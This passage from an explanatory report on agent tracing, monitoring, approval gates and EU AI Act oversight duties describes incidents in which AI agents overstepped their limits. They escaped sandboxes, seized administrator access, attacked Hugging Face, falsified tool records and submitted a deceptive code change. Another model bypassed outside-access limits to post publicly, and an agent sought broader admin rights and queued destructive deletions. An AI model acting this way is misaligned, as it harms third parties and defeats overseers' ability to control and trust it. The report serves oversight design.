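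The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had tried to do so earlier, but found none that had succeeded. They think a significant change is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy to check.

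### Analysts that made mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of further agents. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than the investigators could check.

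They did catch some serious errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst that wrote up the episode did not say this was deceptive. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool records.

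GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its control.

These errors weaken some findings more than others. A person can check in a minute whether a given message appears in a given transcript, but findings about the motive for the attack are much less certain. Analysts classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while roughly 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect these judgments closely and found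 the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and nearly everything else dated from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope excluded earlier episodes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response.

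They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the model that had done most of the work. They also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed nothing that contradicted it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They took no payment apart from credits. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

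OpenAI's report covers a longer period but gives readers less to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. The absence of employees' own words matters most for the weeks before the attack, when they had to decide what the warnings meant.

### The warnings before the attack

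OpenAI lists several occasions on which somebody or something noticed unusual activity.

| Date in 2026 | What raised the warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission; OpenAI doesn't specify the record | OpenAI describes no action at this point |
| 27 June | A security tool's alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to a hacking test and an improvised message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
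| 5 July | A monitoring alert, after an internal service had failed late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service; OpenAI shut it down, replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool's alert about unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face |

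*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) emphasizes that the company had known since late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders had correctly identified the test and the message board, so a more complete record would probably not have changed the decision to let the test continue. In July, OpenAI acted, but treated the problem as a security flaw to repair. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much the communication between agents mattered. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the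 Hugging Face incident* also notes that the investigation of the outage led OpenAI to lock down the software before the company understood the full scale of the activity.

Every internal alert whose source OpenAI specifies came from a network, service or identity record. None came from the agents' transcripts, although the agents discussed their plans openly there. OpenAI had mostly monitored the recorded reasoning of the coding agents its staff used, and had monitored research runs much less. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

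### Recording from outside the agent

Instrumentation usually runs inside the agent's own program, so an agent that can run commands on its machine may be able to bypass it, as with a policy monitor, or to interfere with it. One remedy is to record the agent's actions from somewhere else as well. For the payment of invoice 17, the options would be these:

| Where the recording happens | What it can capture | What it leaves out |
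|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Messages, model calls, the call to `send_payment` | Anything that bypasses the instrumented code |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of an action, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Network | Time, destination and size of each connection | Often which agent on a shared machine made it |
| Bank | Payee, amount and time of the transfer | The review and the messages that led to it |

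Suppose the payment agent writes a short script that contacts the bank directly. The trace would have no `execute_tool` span for the payment, but the operating system could record that a new program started and connected to the bank. Recording at this level works with any agent framework, and the agent's developer doesn't have to add anything.

Operating system records don't show what an action meant. A record of a network connection, for example, doesn't show that the connection carried a payment for a disputed invoice. AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, tries to close this gap by capturing both an agent's exchanges with its model and the operating system's record of what the machine then did. It captures them with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. Matching the two lets a reader compare what the model asked for with what happened.

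An agent may be able to tamper with a recorder even if the recorder runs outside the agent's program. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's infrastructure and could have tampered with any recorder on it. A recorder should therefore send its entries immediately to a system that the agents can't write to. Network records should come from separate equipment for the same reason. OpenAI plans to add more sensors to its machines and to adopt a common standard for monitoring identity, network and administrative activity across its research environments. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI's report contains no results from them yet.

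A tool that captures an agent's exchanges with its model raises the same privacy concerns as storing messages in a trace. Outside recording also covers only the operator's own machines. The company in the invoice example can't install a recorder at the payment service.

### Comparing independent records

The company can compare its trace with the bank's statement. If the statement shows a transfer that has no matching span, the trace missed it. If a span has no matching transfer, either the payment failed or the span is false. If both exist but the amounts differ, one record is wrong, and the bank's is usually better evidence of how much money moved.

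Two incomplete records can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose, in an invented month, the trace contains 180 payments, the gateway's log contains 190, and 171 appear in both. If the two records lose payments independently of each other, the share of the gateway's payments that also appear in the trace estimates the trace's coverage:

171 / 190 = 90%

The estimated total is then 180 / 0.9 = 200 payments. The two records together list 180 + 190 − 171 = 199 different payments, so about one is missing from both. The investigators' search for 100 messages uses the same reasoning, with the message board as the second record.

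The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the two records miss payments independently. If one outage stops both the trace and the gateway's log for an hour, the payments from that hour appear in neither, and the estimated coverage comes out too high. Two records that pass through the same server, or that the same administrator can edit, are a much weaker check on each other than two independent records would be. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's proposal that each party keep its own records is stronger when the parties are different organizations.

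OpenAI connected its agents to the attack through a comparison of this kind. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigators had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack it had recorded, and OpenAI had not linked its records of misbehaving agents to the attack. The record was split in two, like the invoice trace at the payment service, but here there was no shared identifier, so people had to join the halves using details that happened to match.

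### Making later changes visible

Comparison works only if nobody has altered the records in the meantime. The CNCF team's append-only log forbids changes, but a reader has to trust the software and the administrators that enforce the rule. A hash chain gives the reader a way to check. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and from the hash of the entry before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

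Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, ‖ means that the two pieces of text are joined, and *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from an agreed value, *h*₀. In the invoice run, with invented hashes cut to four characters, an edit would have this effect:

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking agent reports a dispute over invoice 17 | 8c1f | 8c1f |
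| 2. Coordinator asks for payment of all twenty | 52ab | e07d |
| 3. Bank accepts the payment of invoice 17 | b94e | 3316 |

Suppose somebody at the company later changes entry 2 to "pay all except 17", so that the payment agent seems to have ignored an instruction. The stored hash, 52ab, no longer matches the entry. If that person replaces it with e07d, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from 52ab. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later hash, and anyone who had kept the original final hash, b94e, would notice the change.

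Someone outside the company therefore has to hold that final hash. A person who controls the entire log can rebuild the chain in seconds, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. If the company sends its newest hash to an auditor every hour, an intruder can still rewrite entries added since the last hash was sent. Sending hashes more often shortens that period and adds little data, since a hash is only a few dozen characters long.

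A chained log of changes to OpenAI's message board could have removed most of the doubt about 19 July, provided that OpenAI had sent the hashes somewhere safe before the agents gained control. It would only have preserved the falsified tool records, which were already false when the logging system received them. A chain also does not reveal an action that never entered the log. If the entry for invoice 17 reads "held for approval", an intact chain shows that nobody has changed those words since the auditor received a hash that covers them, but the auditor still has to ask the bank whether it held the payment.

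## Whether anyone can act on a trace in time

Suppose the trace of the invoice run covers both companies, includes every message and agrees with the bank's records. The payment agent will still pay invoice 17 unless someone reads the trace, recognizes that the payment is wrong and stops it before the money goes out. If all harmful handoffs do equal damage, the effect of oversight is a product of three shares:

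harm prevented = share that reaches a reader × share the reader recognizes × share stopped in time

If a reader sees 90% of harmful handoffs, recognizes half of those as harmful, and does so in time for half of the ones recognized, the company prevents only about 22% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). A better trace can raise the first two shares but does little for the third. People who read a warning may also still respond wrongly. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the alert of 27 June to its source but let the test continue.

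### How many alerts are real

Harmful handoffs are probably rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. In an invented example, a large operator's agents make 1,000,000 handoffs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest.

| | Handoffs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
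| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,090 |

The monitor classifies 99.5% of all handoffs correctly, but only one alert in 57 is real. Even if it caught all 100 harmful handoffs, only 2% of its 5,100 alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless handoff in 11,000. The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues tested had a far higher false-alarm rate.

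A person would need about 170 hours to read all 5,090 alerts at two minutes each. They would spend most of that time on harmless handoffs, and after dismissing fifty false alarms in a row, they may well dismiss the next alert too.

### How much happens during a review

Suppose the same operator's agents make 200 handoffs a minute, so the million takes about three and a half days. If a verdict takes 30 minutes, another 6,000 handoffs go through before it arrives. At the average rate, fewer than one of those would be harmful, but software errors often repeat. If an update makes the coordinator drop the dispute from every batch, the coordinator will keep doing so for the whole half hour.

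A gate avoids this delay by holding a handoff until someone approves it. Holding 1% of handoffs means two a minute, and if each check takes two minutes, the work occupies

2 per minute × 2 minutes = 4 reviewers

without a break. Filling four seats day and night takes about 17 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness.

Four reviewers are also too few in practice, because handoffs don't arrive evenly and people who are always busy can't clear a backlog. With a fifth reviewer, a held handoff would wait a little over a minute on average before its check began. With a sixth, it would wait about 17 seconds. (These waits assume random arrivals and exponentially distributed checking times, the usual starting point in queueing theory.)

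Which handoffs the operator holds matters more than how many reviewers it has. A random 1% would include, on average, one of the 100 harmful handoffs. If the operator held only the handoffs its monitor flagged, about one a minute, checking them would take slightly more than two reviewers, and a person would see 90 of the 100 harmful handoffs. But the monitor would have to flag each handoff before it happened, without any record of what the receiving agent does next.

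### Monitors in use at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months, each within 30 minutes of completion. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those came from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

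That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully. A monitor with the invented example's 0.5% false-alarm rate would have raised at least 50,000 alerts on ten million runs. OpenAI's number may be low because the monitor is accurate, because its threshold for alerts is high, or both. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is useful evidence, but employees can report only what they notice, so nobody knows how many harmful runs both the employees and the monitor missed.

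This monitor reviews each run after it has finished, so it can help OpenAI contain damage but not prevent it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that left little time to act. OpenAI had asked an internal model to improve the training of a small language model, a task with a public leaderboard, and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

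OpenAI paused the model's internal use after this and other incidents, and built a monitor that follows runs in progress. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable when the outcome would not be. If it detects the model bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards and found that they caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates, but says the first version interrupted work unnecessarily and needed tuning.

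This monitor comes closest to what the invoice run needs because it can interrupt work before the damage is complete. But a user who may be in a hurry still makes the final decision.

### How people respond to approval requests

The best recent data on approvals come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

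Many users turn off approval requests. The Decoder, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%, according to the software company Cosmic. Experienced users may have good reasons to trust the agent more, so the increase alone doesn't show carelessness.

Other figures suggest that people approve many requests with little review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions. Most of these actions are probably safe, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. To measure how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one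 request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automatic classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Either or both | 943 (90%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

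These results support a product change that Anthropic was announcing, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A finance manager would probably read a request to spend her company's money more carefully than they did. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so nobody can compare how much the two methods disrupt harmless work. Still, if human review were reliable, only a very large bias could have produced a rate as low as 13.6%. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 12 of the 90 harmful handoffs that the hypothetical monitor flags.

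People seem to review some requests properly. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it. For the invoice run, this suggests asking the manager once about the whole batch and showing her the checking agent's report beside the coordinator's proposed message. If she had to approve twenty payments separately, she would get used to clicking through the requests, including the one for invoice 17.

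### Review afterwards, live alerts and approval in advance

Each time of checking has a different effect on the invoice run.

| | What could happen to invoice 17 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | An auditor finds the wrong payment and asks for the money back | The harm has already happened |
| Live alert | A reviewer stops the transfer if the verdict arrives before the bank acts | Staff on call, and many false alarms |
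| Approval before the handoff | The manager sees the dispute and removes invoice 17 | Every held batch waits, including harmless ones |

Of the three, only review afterwards can use the outcome as evidence. An auditor can compare the payments with the suppliers' complaints, whereas someone approving a handoff has to predict what the payment agent will do. Review afterwards also lets a company check a random sample, which is the only way to estimate how much its monitor misses.

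Live alerts suit harm that builds up over time, such as an agent slowly copying a customer database. They are least useful for quick actions. If the payment agent completes its twenty transfers in a minute, even a fast response from a reviewer, say within five minutes, comes too late.

Approval in advance is the only option that doesn't depend on acting faster than the agent. It requires a program that won't continue without approval. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose such a check for software written by agents. A signed record links each change in the code to the agent sessions that produced it, and the delivery platform rejects the change if the record is missing or can't be verified. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells such platforms, and they report no results from using the design.

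The record in their design must name an accountable person, but naming a reviewer is optional. Even if a reviewer's name were required, it would prove only that someone approved. For a handoff, it would help to record what the approver had on screen and for how long, because an approval after two seconds is weak evidence that anyone compared a message with a report.

### Light supervision or a mandatory gate

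The first objection to gates is that they slow agents down. Companies use agents because they work faster than people, and having a person review each handoff removes much of that advantage. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a human reviewer would technically satisfy the EU's oversight rule but defeat its purpose. Anthropic's experiment supports this argument. Its testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, so a gate on every action can make reviewers worse at the important checks.

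Many actions are also easy to undo. If the checking agent sorts an invoice into the wrong folder, somebody can move it back, so reviewing a sample each week is enough.

Gates make more sense for actions that nobody can reverse and for grants of wide authority. Anthropic reports an example of each from its own staff's work. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. The automatic classifier blocked both. A gate makes sense for the second request even though someone could later withdraw the role, because the agent could do a great deal of harm before then. Checking the grant once also takes less work than checking every later use.

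A simple calculation can help decide where a human check is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a held handoff is harmful, *r* the share of harmful handoffs that a reviewer stops, *L* the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and *k* the cost of a check. The check pays for itself when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a two-minute check costs €2 and reviewers stop half of the harmful handoffs they see. If the operator in the invented example checked every handoff, *p* would be one in 10,000, and the checks would pay for themselves only if a harmful handoff caused a loss of more than €40,000. If the operator checked only the handoffs that the monitor flagged, *p* would be about 1.8%, and the break-even loss would be about €230. Even if reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the harmful handoffs they saw, the break-even loss for flagged handoffs would be about €830.

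The formula leaves out the cost of delay and harm that can't be measured in money, but the comparison still shows that human checks become far more useful when an automatic check chooses what people see. A rule can also send a case to a person regardless of the monitor's result. The invoice company could do this for any payment to a new supplier, any payment above a set amount, and any batch in which the checking agent reported a dispute. Anthropic, which argues for fewer requests, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

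A gate also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. Waiting is the safe default for a bank transfer, but it could be the more dangerous choice for an agent shutting down an overheating machine.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. These fall into two groups: uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that working in a listed field isn't enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 6 sets further conditions.

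The Act has no legal category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify them by what they do and whom they affect. They do not normally consider an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments high-risk, but they do consider one that assesses creditworthiness high-risk. The invoice run would therefore probably fall outside these duties, although data protection and payment law would still apply.

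Four of the Act's articles matter most for traces. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is the organization that uses the system.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events over its lifetime |
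| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs of high-risk AI systems: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support monitoring after the system is sold, and to let deployers monitor its operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Logs for all other high-risk systems must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and the article doesn't mention handoffs between agents.

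The European Commission's *Article 14* requires more than recording. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article does not require a person to approve every action.

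Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Awareness is a modest requirement, and it may do little if the system sends reviewers hundreds of requests a day. The article sets no limit on that number.

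The duties for deployers cover more of what happens once a trace reveals a problem. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that hands work to another company's agent might therefore have no duty to keep that agent's logs. Article 19 would cover the other company if it were the provider of a high-risk system, but its agent may not count as one on its own.

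As of October 2026, none of these duties applied to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. The law firm Cooley says the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for some systems already in use.

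### Whether a compliant log would explain a handoff

Suppose the company also uses agents to decide which private customers may buy on credit, a use the Act covers. In one run, a checking agent reports that one debt on a customer's file is disputed. The coordinator leaves the dispute out of its message, and a third agent refuses the customer credit.

| Overseer's question | What the articles require | What the log could still lack |
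|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Text of the coordinator's message |
| Under whose authority? | No specific record | Who authorized the third agent to decide |
| Was it allowed? | No specific record of a policy check | The rule, the evidence and the verdict |
| What caused the refusal? | Traceability suited to the system's purpose | The report and message in a form a reader can compare |
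| Could anyone stop it in time? | Assigned overseers and a way to halt the system | Whether an overseer saw the case before the refusal |

The company might argue that a log with the three agents' names, times and final outputs serves the purposes in Article 12. A strict authority could reply that nobody can identify the risk in this system without a record of the message that left out the dispute. The second reading seems better, because losing information between agents is a foreseeable risk, but the text doesn't settle the question.

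Researchers who have examined the question mostly agree that a bare log is not enough for oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support the oversight that Article 14 requires. Oversight needs a record that makes clear what each entry means and how the entries relate to one another. Even then, the record is only evidence toward compliance, because a log can't prove that somebody oversaw the system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that in a system of agents, no single log contains the complete decision because the evidence is spread across several.

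*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes a minimum set of extra fields, including each transfer of authority, the points at which a person could exercise oversight, and who owned the final decision. In the credit run, someone reading the trace could use these fields to answer the question about authority and see whether anybody reviewed the refusal. They would not necessarily be able to tell that the dispute was missing from the message. The proposal is an interpretation of Article 12 that no regulator has adopted.

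*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, partly to prepare for Article 12. Developers could then inspect model calls and diagnose errors, but the researchers judged the company only partly compliant. The tool recorded which customer organization had used the system but not which person had checked a result. Article 12 requires that person's identity only for remote biometric identification, but the same gap would affect anyone trying to find out who approved a handoff. Closing it would have meant changing how users log in and storing more personal data about them.

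Overseeing a chain of agents may be harder than logging it. Nannini and colleagues point to chains in which agents delegate to one another and no person sees the intermediate outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 presupposes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight has structural limits when it only reacts to what agents do, and calls for anticipatory oversight instead. In the credit run, this could mean that the company decides, before any customer applies, to send every disputed debt to a person. It could apply this rule with an automatic check and a few human decisions, without anyone watching the other handoffs.

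More detailed guidance may still come before the duties apply. European standards bodies are drafting one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on the logging of AI systems. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on agents as of early 2026. The Act sets required outcomes and leaves the design to companies. Until a standard or an authority specifies what a handoff record must contain, a company that wants to find a dropped dispute has to choose the record's fields itself.
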